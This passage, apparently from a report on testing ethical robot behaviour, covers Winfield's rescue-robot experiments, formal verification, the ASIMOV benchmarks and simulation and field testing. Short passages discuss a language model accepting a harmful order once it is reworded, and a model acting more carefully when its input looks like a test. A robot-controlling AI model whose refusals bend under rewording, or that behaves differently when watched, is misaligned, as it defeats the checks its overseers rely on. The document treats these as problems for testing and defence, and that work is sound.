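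The team tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robots H and H2, which stood in for people, drove straight ahead, swerved to avoid obstacles and could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A, projecting each one ten seconds ahead. Instead of the simple rule, the program used weighted scores that drew A towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

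On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When the team added H, A drove into H's path each time and made H swerve away from the hole. The team then added H2, at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the experiment 33 times. A saved at least one of the two in 19 runs (about 58%), including 3 runs (9%) in which it saved both. In the other 14 runs, both H and H2 reached the hole.

Robot A sometimes turned towards one robot and then the other, and reached neither. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) calls this "dithering". The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its last choice, and since H and H2 were in equal danger, neither had priority for long. Many of the rescues were partly due to luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to H or H2 slightly earlier, and A was already on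 its way there when the engine detected the danger to the other.

Each half-second decision may have been correct under the rule, because saving H and saving H2 were equally good. The fault was A's wavering between them, which appeared only over several seconds. A test that presents one situation at a time, as the table does, would not have revealed it. The fix may be as simple as making A keep to its first choice unless the danger changes, but a designer has to see the wavering before thinking of a fix.

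The set-up was also easier for A than a street or a harbour would be. A tracking system gave A the positions of the other robots, the programmers had entered the hole in the simulation, and the rescues worked only because H swerved, which a frightened person might not do. Winfield does not claim that an ethicist would accept A as ethical in any formal sense. Three years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group that had put even limited moral principles into a real robot, and they classed most earlier work, including Arkin's, as theory or simulation.

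### Proving that the robot picks the least bad action

Thirty-three runs can expose a fault but cannot show that no others exist. A model checker can show this, at least within a finite model. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied one to a consequence engine, which they first had to rewrite in a language the checker could examine. The rewritten engine adds up the severity of each action's outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the rewrite as a move from numerical scores to logical reasoning about how bad an outcome is and who suffers it.

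The team replaced the arena with a grid of five by five squares and put the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The team therefore checked a weaker property, which for the first human, h₁, is

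□[(B(r, danger(h₁)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h₁))) → □¬B(r, h₁(hole))]

Here □ means "always", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and B(r, …) means that robot r has registered the statement in brackets as true. In words, whenever the robot registers that h₁ is in danger and that it has a safe path to h₁, it will never later register that h₁ has fallen into the hole.

The outer brackets make the first □ cover the whole line. Dennis and colleagues explain it that way, but they print the □ in front of the condition alone. As printed, the property concerns only runs in which h₁ is in danger at every moment. There are no such runs, because the robot cannot detect any danger until the humans have moved, so every robot would satisfy the property, including one that never rescued anybody. This is probably a slip of notation, but it shows that people have to validate a formal property as carefully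 as a mission order.

The team proved the same property for the second human, h₂. Yet when they used a program to calculate probabilities from the model, h₂ fell into the hole with a probability of 0.71875, while h₁ never did. These results are consistent because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, and whenever both humans were then in danger, the hole blocked its way to h₂. It had no safe path, so it did not break the property. A robot can thus obey a rule to rescue people whenever it can, yet still move to a place from which it cannot reach them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine considers only one action at a time and cannot recognise an action that will leave it with only bad options.

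They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, a human collides with something, the robot falls, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The engine never selected an action in which a human fell unless a human also fell under every other action.

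This guarantee may fail when more people are involved. If an engine adds up Winfield's scores for everyone affected, bumping into three people at low speed scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so the engine would let that person fall. Testing the 65,536 cases could not reveal this, because no action in them involves colliding with more than one person.

The proofs hold only if the simulator predicts outcomes correctly and people have already chosen the right priorities. They also assume that an outcome is equally bad in every context, and they cover the rewritten engine, not the program that drove the e-pucks. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Dennis and Fisher proved that an agent never carries out a plan labelled unethical in its data unless it has no plan labelled ethical, in which case it picks the least unethical. If a label is wrong, the agent could act unethically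 even though the proof still holds.

### Robots directed by language models

The governor and the consequence engine both depend on a short list of statements or outcomes that programmers wrote. Developers now also use vision-language models, which take text and images and answer in text, to plan a robot's tasks. Vision-language-action models also produce motor commands. Requests and camera images can vary without limit, so testers give such a model a sample of situations and count its mistakes.

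Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks work in this way. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which was built from real scenes and hospital injury reports and contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The team also generated "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules, to steer the model's behaviour. The best alignment rate was 84.3%, meaning that about one answer in six did not match the benchmark.

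Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0, a smaller set with better human labels. In one item, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her so. The model has to pick the likeliest injury from a list, rate its severity, and judge how the robot's action would change the danger. Other items use short generated videos of accidents, or images together with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The results date from September 2025:

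| Task | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 319 | 92.3% correct, the average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge the effect of an action in the same scenes | 319 | Best models 74% correct |
| Find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury in a video | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Point only to objects that the robot can handle within its limits | 164 | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

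The models were much better at recognising a danger described in text than at judging what to do about it, and most recognised fewer dangers in videos. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones. This matters at a distance because a robot that has lost its link cannot use a large model in a data centre.

Two of the scores need careful interpretation. Jindal and colleagues count a violation if the model points to any object that breaks the limit, so a model that never pointed to anything would have no violations. Testers also need to measure how often the model points to objects it may handle. In the videos, the correct moment is an average of human answers, and the team kept videos in which those answers had a standard deviation of up to one second. Some raters would therefore have missed the half-second window too, so part of the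 models' apparent error may be disagreement among raters.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, it assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task's progress only 57.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 20%, but this is still a weakness in a robot whose next step depends on knowing how far it has got.

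On the same day in July 2026, Google announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model behaves when it controls a robot's tools. It measures, for instance, whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keeping the robot from attempting tasks it is unlikely to manage, and asking a human when an instruction or scene is unclear. An operator who sends a robot out of contact can use the results for the first three. The fourth is of little use there because nobody will answer, so testers would have to find out what the model does when it asks for help and gets no reply.

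*ARC (2026)* argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* is similarly cautious, describing the ability of the company's models to stop when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Why task success is not restraint

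Suppose a language model controls a simulated humanoid in household tasks and succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes. That figure measures the robot's competence, but not whether it would refrain from acting when it should.

A test that scores only whether a robot fetches a cup will record a success even if the robot knocks a child over on the way, and a failure if it stops because the child is in its path. The 40 failures could therefore all have been harmless, and some of the 60 successes could have involved movements that would be unacceptable in a kitchen. To measure restraint, testers need to include episodes in which the robot should stop or refuse, and score them separately.

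Greater competence can make a robot more dangerous. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested an agent controlling a simulated robot arm, comparing its original software with versions improved through experience. All seven unsafe test episodes came from improved versions. The original software used up its permitted requests more often, so it grasped fewer objects and had fewer chances to do harm.

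The researchers traced all seven accidents to the same part of the gripper. The agent's tools reported the position of the gripper's tip, but the back of one finger was 12 millimetres lower when the gripper pointed straight down. In six episodes the agent moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left the finger only a fraction of a millimetre clear, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. The agent could learn that an episode had been unsafe, but nothing it observed showed how much more clearance it needed, and a written instruction to be careful would not have given it that number.

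### When people disagree about the right answer

A benchmark for ethical dilemmas needs correct answers to compare the machine's choices with. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposal for an "ethical Turing test", in which testers compare a machine's choice with that of an ethicist. But if two ethicists disagree, whether the machine passes depends on which one the testers asked.

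Menon and Alexander (2018) point out in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that in many fields people have not agreed on what an autonomous system should do. They discuss a self-driving car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck. Human drivers often do the same. This reduces the risk to the car's own passengers but puts more of the risk on the people in the small car, who have not consented to it.

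Menon and Alexander describe different policies for sharing out risk, which can give different right answers to the same question. Suppose one group of people faces 10 units of risk from a robot and another faces 4, and engineers can remove 6 units in total. Under a policy of equal improvement, they remove 3 from each group, leaving 7 and 1. Under a policy of equal outcomes, they remove all 6 from the first group, leaving 4 and 4. The total is 8 either way, so testers who measure only total harm cannot tell the policies apart. If they measure harm to each group separately, they can verify that a robot follows the chosen policy. Menon and Alexander want developers to justify their choice of policy openly in the safety case, the argument that a system is acceptably safe.

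Jindal and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by removing disputed items. Five people rated each written scene and each video. The researchers dropped written scenes on which the raters disagreed too much, and set the agreement threshold for videos at 60%, or three raters out of five. For images, they required 80% agreement that a forbidden object was present. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they measure only a model's performance on cases where most people agree, and a working robot will also face disputed cases.

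Testers can limit certification to checking that a robot respects prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts. A pass then has a clear meaning, provided that each prohibition states the context in which it applies. Even "do not drive into people" has exceptions, since Winfield's robot was designed to risk a collision to prevent a fall. In disputed cases, a robot in contact with its operator can stop and ask. If the robot will be out of contact, the operator has to choose a policy beforehand and have testers check that the robot follows it, or keep the robot away from places where such cases are likely.

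### Rewording, recognition and independent checks

A language model may refuse an order in one wording and accept it in another. It might refuse to lock a patient in a room but agree to close the door and keep it shut until morning. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) studies how to measure and predict such shifts in robot planners that use vision-language models.

Testers can treat many wordings of a harmful order as a single test, which the model passes only if it refuses all of them. A model that refuses each wording 98% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 67% chance of passing a test with twenty wordings (0.98²⁰). In practice its mistakes would probably cluster around certain phrases, which testers could then look for. The test set also needs harmless orders that resemble the harmful ones, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

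A model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test is harder to deal with. A multiple-choice question about a child and a pill is not much like a robot's ordinary work, and a generated video may have a recognisable look. A model could have learned to be more careful with such material than in a real kitchen, even if nobody intended it. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Testers could instead add a single hazard to recordings of ordinary work, keep some scenarios unpublished, and compare how often the model stops or refuses in tests and in service. None of these steps can prove that the model behaves the same way in both.

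These weaknesses matter less if the model cannot control the motors directly. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several programs that sit between a model and a robot. One of them, Safety Chip, checks each proposed action against rules about what may happen and when. It blocks any action that breaks the rules and prompts the model for another. Another program, CORE, marks unsafe regions in what the robot sees and filters its control commands. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach, from reasoning about what an action means down to separate systems for avoiding collisions.

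On the search robot, a language model might plan the route while a checker blocked any command to rise above 20 metres near the shipping lane. The checker could be small enough for the kind of proof that Dennis and colleagues produced, and its enforcement of that one limit would not depend on how the order was worded or whether the model had detected a test. This design is Arkin's governor with a language model in place of the software that proposed the attacks.

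A checker can miss hazards when its inputs are incomplete or wrong. If it had received only the position of the gripper's tip, it would have let the finger hit the table, and if it relies on the same vision model as the planner, both may overlook the same swimmer. Prompting the model for another action also gives it another chance to propose a harmful one that the rules don't cover, so testers should measure what gets through after many attempts. Above all, a checker that only blocks actions cannot make a robot help anyone. It could stop the search robot from surfacing under a ship, but whether the robot breaks off its search to help a life raft would still depend on the planner, whose behaviour testers can only sample.

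## What can simulation show, and when should it be believed?

Simulation is usually the cheapest way to sample a robot's behaviour when testers cannot check every case. They run the robot's software in a computer model of the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings, so no real vehicle is lost if the software fails. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing. Among those that focused on the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and only 13 with real-world tests.

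A simulation result describes what happens in the model. It also holds at sea only if the model matches the sea in the ways that determine the outcome, and testers need separate evidence that it does.

### Building a campaign

A simulation campaign starts from what the robot must do, what could go wrong and what the law requires. The search robot's mission orders provide 15 transitions to test. Engineers add hazards, such as a drifting compass or a boat the sonar misses. Lawyers and mariners add legal situations, such as a closed area or people in the water.

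In one of the resulting scenarios, a trawler approaches the surfaced robot from astern. Testers then choose which details to vary and use the operational design domain to decide how far. If the approval will cover currents of up to two knots, the tests should include currents of two knots and slightly more, because a robot may drift out of its domain before it can react.

Each run needs a written test case, which Chur and colleagues divide into a precondition, a test input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. Their example is a restaurant robot that must not hit people or exceed 0.8 metres per second. In one possible test, the robot starts at the kitchen with a correct map and a bowl of soup on its tray (the precondition). It receives an order to go to table 4, and a guest pushes a chair into its path (the input). The robot should slow down and go round the chair (the expected outcome).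 Afterwards the soup should be at the table, and the log should contain no collisions or speeds above the limit (the postcondition).

Testers have to set the pass criteria before the first run. Otherwise, someone who sees the trawler pass at 940 metres may decide that this is close enough to the required 1,000. The criteria should also use true distances, not the robot's own measurements. A simulator stores the exact position of every vessel, including those the robot never detected, so testers can catch a robot that reports success even though a silent fishing boat is 300 metres away. At sea they would need a separate tracking system to do the same.

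Simulators sometimes produce different outcomes from identical runs, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls flakiness. Some scenarios are therefore worth running several times without changing anything. If the robot fails in one of ten identical runs, the fault may lie in the robot or the simulator, and engineers need to know which before they repair anything.

After a repair, testers rerun the whole campaign. Suppose engineers fix the trawler failure by making the robot turn away from vessels at 1,500 metres instead of 1,100. It now passes that scenario, but it can no longer go between two ships anchored 2,400 metres apart on its way to area B, so it runs out of time. Rerunning only the failed scenario would have missed this. Reruns depend on good records. In 2021, Brutzman and colleagues proposed archiving mission orders, vehicle tracks and sensor records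 together, because experiments are otherwise "unrepeatable, transient".

### Choosing what to run

Nobody can run every variation, so the choice of runs limits what a campaign can reveal. Coverage is the share of some list that the runs have exercised, so the figure means little without the list. A handful of runs in a flat calm could cover all 15 transitions of the search mission, but testers would learn nothing from them about rough weather. Distance is no better as a measure. In *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019) point out that even billions of miles on wide, well-marked motorways would not show that a car can handle a congested city. By February 2019 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on roads and over 7 billion in simulation.

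In random sampling, a program chooses the details of each run at random. If it draws trawler encounters in the proportions that occur in a particular strait, the share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate in the simulated strait. But random sampling can easily miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one encounter in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of turning up in 1,000 random runs.

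Combinatorial testing spreads a small number of runs evenly over combinations of details. Four factors with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Often a failure needs only two particular values to coincide, so testers may settle for covering every pair. There are six ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. Each run contains six of them, so testers need at least nine runs, and nine are enough:

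| Run | Current | Vessel approaches from | Sea | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 knots | Ahead | Calm | Full |
| 2 | 0 knots | Side | Moderate | Half |
| 3 | 0 knots | Astern | Rough | Low |
| 4 | 1 knot | Ahead | Moderate | Low |
| 5 | 1 knot | Side | Rough | Full |
| 6 | 1 knot | Astern | Calm | Half |
| 7 | 2 knots | Ahead | Rough | Half |
| 8 | 2 knots | Side | Calm | Low |
| 9 | 2 knots | Astern | Moderate | Full |

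These runs would miss a failure that occurs only with a two-knot current, a rough sea and a low battery together. Run 7 comes closest, but its battery is half full. The nine runs contain only a third of all three-way combinations.

Adaptive search uses the result of each run to choose the next. If the trawler passes the robot at 1,400 metres in the first run, the program changes the trawler's course and speed slightly, keeps the changes that bring it closer, and continues until a run breaks the 1,000-metre limit or testing time runs out.

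Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, applied this method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. They began with five scenes based on its real work, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces. Their program, Surrealist, moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to reduce the robot's smallest distance from them. The robot passed a test only if it reached its goal in time without a collision. One experimental navigation program passed 40.3% of Surrealist's tests, and a newer one passed 71.2%.

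Neither figure estimates how often ANYmal would succeed in a factory, because Surrealist looked for difficult tests. The comparison also favours the newer program, since Surrealist had fitted the obstacles to the older program's weaknesses. The team generated a further set of tests against the newer program, and the fairest comparison would run both programs on both sets. The manufacturer, ANYbotics, then used the method for six months on its released software and four candidates to replace it. It has kept the results confidential, but its engineers reported, in a survey that only eight of them answered, that the method found faults manual testing had missed.

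All these methods can run entirely on an ordinary computer, but running them that way may hide faults that depend on the robot's own electronics. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect some of the real equipment to the simulated world. For example, the restaurant robot's own computer might receive simulated camera images and send commands to simulated wheels. If the computer is busy and sends a stop command half a second late, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels another 40 centimetres and could hit a guest. A fast desktop machine might never show the delay. Engineers may also change the software before installing it on the robot. Those interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, described compressing their models for use in a vehicle and then repeating the simulation tests.

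### Four naval missions

The Naval Postgraduate School group rehearses missions in its AUV Workbench, an open-source simulator for underwater, surface and air vehicles. The Workbench reads AVCL orders directly, calculates the vehicle's movements from a detailed model of the forces on it, and can replay recorded missions. Brutzman and colleagues designed four missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | What the robot does | What makes it difficult | What people do |
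|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Searches near the sailor's last known position and keeps watch until rescue | It must act at once and stay out of the rescuers' way | Order it to stand off, or steer it themselves |
| Lifeboat tracking | Finds a lifeboat beyond the horizon, follows it and reports its position | The link may fail and fuel may run low | Give instructions in advance, or pass control to another ship |
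| Pirate attack | Finds a threatened merchant ship, identifies the boats around it, warns the pirates and attacks if authorised | It must show restraint over a long period | Confirm which boats are hostile and authorise lethal force |
| Decoy on a hospital ship | Responds to the radio signals of an apparent enemy warship | An enemy is trying to provoke a mistaken attack | Approve or refuse the counterattack |

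The robot needs detailed fallback orders even when it is unarmed. If it runs low on fuel while following the lifeboat, it tries to land on the boat, attach itself to it or drift nearby, and it keeps a beacon running while it has power. The pirate mission leaves open whether a robot that is short of ammunition should fight to the end or hold some in reserve. Testers cannot write a pass criterion for that case until somebody decides.

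*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) describes the hospital-ship mission from both sides. The enemy studies a hospital ship in harbour, secretly boards it and fixes devices to its upper decks that imitate a warship's signals. They then withdraw to safety, switch on the devices and watch. A nearby naval force has a swarm of armed robots on guard, with orders to respond to threatening signals above a set strength.

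In one version of the defenders' orders, the robots detect the signals, move towards them and attack. The diagram lists sinking a terrorist boat as success and damaging or sinking the hospital ship as failure, but it includes no step for telling the two apart before the attack. Here the robots hit the hospital ship, which the laws of war protect, and the navy has committed a war crime. The diagram marks lethal force as already authorised, so somebody gave permission before anyone knew what the target would be.

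The other version adds two steps after the robots move towards the signals. The robots try to classify the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses because the source is a hospital ship. The robots hold their fire, the force goes on alert, and the search for the intruders begins.

This scripted demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how often it would. The outcome follows from the script, in which the robots' information is good enough and the person makes the right decision. In a real harbour, the robots might misidentify the ship, or an officer with seconds to decide might trust the signals and approve the attack. The link might also fail, so the robots would need an order to hold fire if they received no answer. Brutzman and colleagues argue that the added steps speed up the defence because the force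 starts looking for the real enemy sooner. That may be true when the signals are false, but the same steps delay the defence during a genuine attack.

Testers could measure these effects by showing serving officers several hundred simulated alarms, some false and some genuine, and varying the image quality and the time available. They would need to report wrongly approved and wrongly refused attacks separately.

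The group had not reached that stage by 2020. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) still describes runs in the Workbench as "expected" to show the missions working or reveal hidden flaws. That December, the programmer Jon Cefalu demonstrated a tool that tests every variation of a mission's decision logic and detects loops, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. It checks the orders but not how the vehicle behaves in the water. The next steps the group listed were massive testing of hardware and software in physically realistic virtual environments, then field trials.

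The Workbench suits questions about how a vehicle moves and follows its orders. Questions about how robots would affect a battle need a combat simulation such as COMBATXXI, the Combined Arms Analysis Tool for the 21st Century. Teters (2013), in *Enhancing entity level knowledge representation and environmental sensing in COMBATXXI*, used unmanned aircraft to work on what individual units in the simulation can sense and know. Miller (2016), in *Hierarchical Task Network Prototyping in Unity3D*, dealt with programming units by breaking each task into smaller ones. Such a simulation could help show whether a decoy in harbour would draw the robots away from a real attack elsewhere. But the simulated enemies would follow behaviour that a programmer had written, whereas real ones can change their plans after watching the robots.

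### Measuring the gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the world. Chur and colleagues list friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among its causes. A simulated sonar may return clean echoes where a real one also picks up the seabed, the surface and passing shoals. A small error in the friction value can decide whether a simulated gripper holds a sample bottle or drops it. People add further uncertainty, since a real swimmer might freeze, wave or grab the robot, while a simulated one may keep swimming.

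A simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another. According to the engineers in *In the Driver's Seat*, a simulation that is adequate for testing how a self-driving car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing what its sensors perceive or how its hardware keeps time. They said lighting, shadows and reflections are costly or difficult to reproduce. For the search robot, a simple model might be enough to check that it goes to area C after a constraint ends, but not to show that it would detect a wooden boat in a choppy sea.

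The direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same scenarios in both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports hundreds of such tests, with matching road layouts and obstacles, in pure simulation, two combinations of real and simulated parts, and fully physical tests. Differences in what the system perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in steering and braking did. Mixed-reality testing, which keeps the complexity of real sensors, was the only alternative that reproduced the failures seen in physical tests. Engineers with a limited budget should therefore probably improve the simulated sensors before the simulated steering and braking, at least for vehicles that depend on vision.

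Even with matched tests, a single figure for agreement can mislead. Suppose testers stage 100 vessel encounters in a bay and repeat each one in simulation:

| | Robot fails in the bay | Robot passes in the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails in simulation | 8 | 12 |
| Robot passes in simulation | 4 | 76 |

The simulated and real results agree in 84 of the 100 cases, but a useless simulator in which the robot always passed would agree in 88. It is more useful to know that simulation missed 4 of the 12 real failures. The 12 false alarms matter less for safety, although engineers may waste weeks on them or make the robot needlessly cautious.

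How testers define agreement also matters. *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation* (Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to film two drones in a real test hall and in a virtual copy of it. In each setting, each drone would fly as intended, stray by less than 25 centimetres, stray further, and hit a wall, giving 16 videos in total. Viewers would rate how much they trusted the drone in each video. If the ratings of real and simulated flights did not differ significantly, the team would treat simulation as a valid substitute.

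This test is too easy to pass. With only ten viewers, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so the simulator is more likely to pass in a smaller study. A better method is to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, such as half a point on a seven-point scale, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

Field data can also narrow the gap. Engineers may adjust the simulated sonar until its errors match those recorded in the bay, which is part of what researchers call real2sim. They then need new recordings to check the result, because the model will fit the data they used to adjust it.

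Matched tests help least with adversaries, because a navy cannot make a real enemy repeat an attack under controlled conditions. Coley and colleagues note that self-driving cars work in a relatively benign environment, while a military simulation must represent opponents' tactics in detail and the contest over radio signals. A navy can hire people to play the enemy in exercises and compare their behaviour with the simulated enemy's. This comparison shows only whether the model resembles the navy's own idea of its opponents, which may be wrong.

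### What approving bodies ask for

An authority that relies on simulated results has to judge the simulator as well as the robot. Aviation authorities already approve full-flight simulators for training pilots. In 1985 NATO published a report on how to validate simulations of missile systems, after finding that validation procedures were generally lacking. Makers of large vehicles can use simulation to show that a vehicle resists rolling over, but when Coley and colleagues wrote in 2019, the makers chose the software themselves and submitted a justification. There were then no formal rules for approving self-driving vehicles or for accrediting the simulators used to test them.

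Coley and colleagues recommended stricter treatment for autonomous systems. Developers would build the simulation tools by established methods for safety-critical systems, and testers would demonstrate a statistically significant correlation between the tools' output and real observations. They also suggested certifying in stages. Engineers would first test a sensor against a highly detailed model, then use a simpler, approved version of that model to test the whole vehicle. This saves computing time, but the simpler version must reproduce the errors that matter to the vehicle's decisions.

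Correlation between simulated and real results is too weak a requirement. If simulated stopping distances were always exactly half the real ones, the two would correlate perfectly, and a robot that passed in simulation could still run somebody over. With 1,000 comparisons, even a weak correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant. An authority should ask for the size of the error, in units relevant to the decision. Suppose matched tests show that the simulator overstates the closest distance to a vessel by no more than 50 metres in 95% of encounters. Testers could then require 1,050 metres in simulation to support a minimum distance of 1,000 metres at sea, but they would still have to allow for the 5% of encounters in which the overstatement is larger.

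Some of the missing rules now exist. Under European Union rules adopted in 2022, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles who rely on virtual tests must show that their simulation tools are credible, including by comparing them with physical tests. In the US Department of Defense, accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accrediting a simulator for the search robot's turning circle therefore does not establish that it models the robot's sonar accurately. Navies also have less to borrow from industry for sonar, because carmakers don't need sonar models.

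### Failures that nobody imagined

Sceptics object that developers test only for the failures they have imagined. If so, when a robot passes every test, an officer may learn more about which failures the developers imagined than about how the robot will behave.

Randomised and adaptive searches partly answer this objection because they can find combinations that nobody thought of, as the ANYbotics engineers reported. But they can vary only what the simulator contains. The tests that Khatiri and colleagues describe varied static obstacles and the robot's starting point, so running Surrealist for longer could not have shown how ANYmal responds to a forklift reversing towards it. Similarly, if the simulated trawler has no nets, varying its speed and course will not reveal that the search robot gets caught in them.

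People outside the development team can supply such missing things. A fisherman would probably think of nets, and a coastguard officer of rafts and swimmers. Software may also help. Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3, which generated interesting and occasionally outlandish events in response to the robot's actions. Most such events may be useless, but a person can discard them quickly, and a good one may suggest a new kind of hazard to simulate.

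Even honest developers who see every test scenario may adjust the robot until it passes those scenarios and little else. An independent body can check for this with a hidden test set, keeping several hundred scenarios secret and telling the developers only how many the robot passed. If it passes 99% of the public scenarios and 80% of similar secret ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the public set. The secret set covers only situations its authors imagined, and it becomes less useful as developers submit one version after another, so its owners must keep replacing scenarios.

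Real events can supply scenarios that none of these people thought of. The original version of Surrealist, designed for drones, can rebuild a real flight from its log and then vary the surroundings to make the situation harder. A near miss can thus become a set of new, related scenarios. Khatiri and colleagues left applying this method to ANYmal for later work.

Field trials also give a rough idea of how much the simulator still leaves out. Suppose that in 50 trials of the search robot, testers record four kinds of event that the simulator could not represent, each only once: a net, a seal, a floating container and a diver. A standard estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, divides the number of kinds seen only once by the number of trials. Here that gives 4/50, or about one new kind of event in every 12 or 13 further trials. A million simulated runs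 would not have produced that figure, because none of the four events could have occurred in them.

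## What do field tests add, and how many are enough?

Field tests can expose a robot to things that nobody put into the simulator, but they are slow and expensive, and testers need many of them to show that a robot fails very rarely. Testers therefore have to decide what to use field tests for and how much they can conclude from a run of successes.

### From the test tank to Monterey Bay

The Naval Postgraduate School group began building its first underwater robot, Phoenix, in 1990. Phoenix was about six feet long and weighed about 500 pounds. Four thrusters across its body let it manoeuvre almost like a helicopter, so it could work in a swimming pool and later in a deeper test tank. There the engineers built the control software from the lowest level up, checking that the robot could move its control surfaces and run its thrusters correctly in response to its sonar and its depth, speed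 and heading sensors. An operator watched from the side, connected to the robot by a floating cable.

Meanwhile, the group developed the mission software, which chose the robot's tasks, by running many simulations. The robot's small computer could not run this software, so the engineers added a second computer, linked the two, and returned to the tank to check that the computers could carry out simple missions together. Before going to sea, they also installed a navigation system that used satellite fixes and water speed to correct its drift. A tank is too small to show how far such a system drifts over a long passage, so they had to test that later in Monterey Bay.

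The group designed a larger robot, Aries, for surveys in the open ocean. Aries had no cross-body thrusters, so the group could not spend long periods debugging it in the tank. They tested its mission software in the AUV Workbench simulator instead, and then in the bay.

Neither robot's sea trials included the three-way branching described earlier. Phoenix followed a script with no planned response to a failed task. Aries could take one next step after a success and another after a failure, but the group had not yet thought of a separate ending for constraints. The trials therefore showed that the layered software could control a robot at sea and follow simple branching orders, but not that a robot would detect in time that it was about to break an ethical limit and then take the correct next step. Testing this would not take many resources. Five of the search mission's 15 transitions follow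 a constraint ending, and a boat crossing the robot's path during each of the first four goals should trigger four of them.

### What only physical trials reveal

Some faults arise from the way real parts affect one another. The current in a motor cable may disturb the compass, or a battery that lasts ten hours in the workshop may last seven in cold water. Waves may wash over the antenna and delay a satellite fix, keeping the robot at the surface among ships for longer than planned. Engineers can simulate these effects once they know about them, but they usually discover them at sea.

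Field tests also include the crew. A technician may load last week's chart or misread a status light, and a simulation that begins with the robot already in the water will not include either mistake.

Safety precautions can change a field test's result, however. Suppose a support boat follows the search robot in case something goes wrong. If the boat comes within 1,000 metres, the robot should treat it as a surface vessel and end its task. The testers can keep the boat further away, where it is less useful in an emergency, or they can tell the robot to ignore it, but then they are no longer testing the software that will go into service.

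Operators who intervene during a field test also prevent some of the failures that testers want to count. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers of self-driving cars put trained operators behind the wheel and afterwards worked out what the car would have done without them, which is itself a kind of simulation. Testers should report every intervention along with the collisions, because the operator may be largely responsible for a record without collisions.

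### How many trials without a failure?

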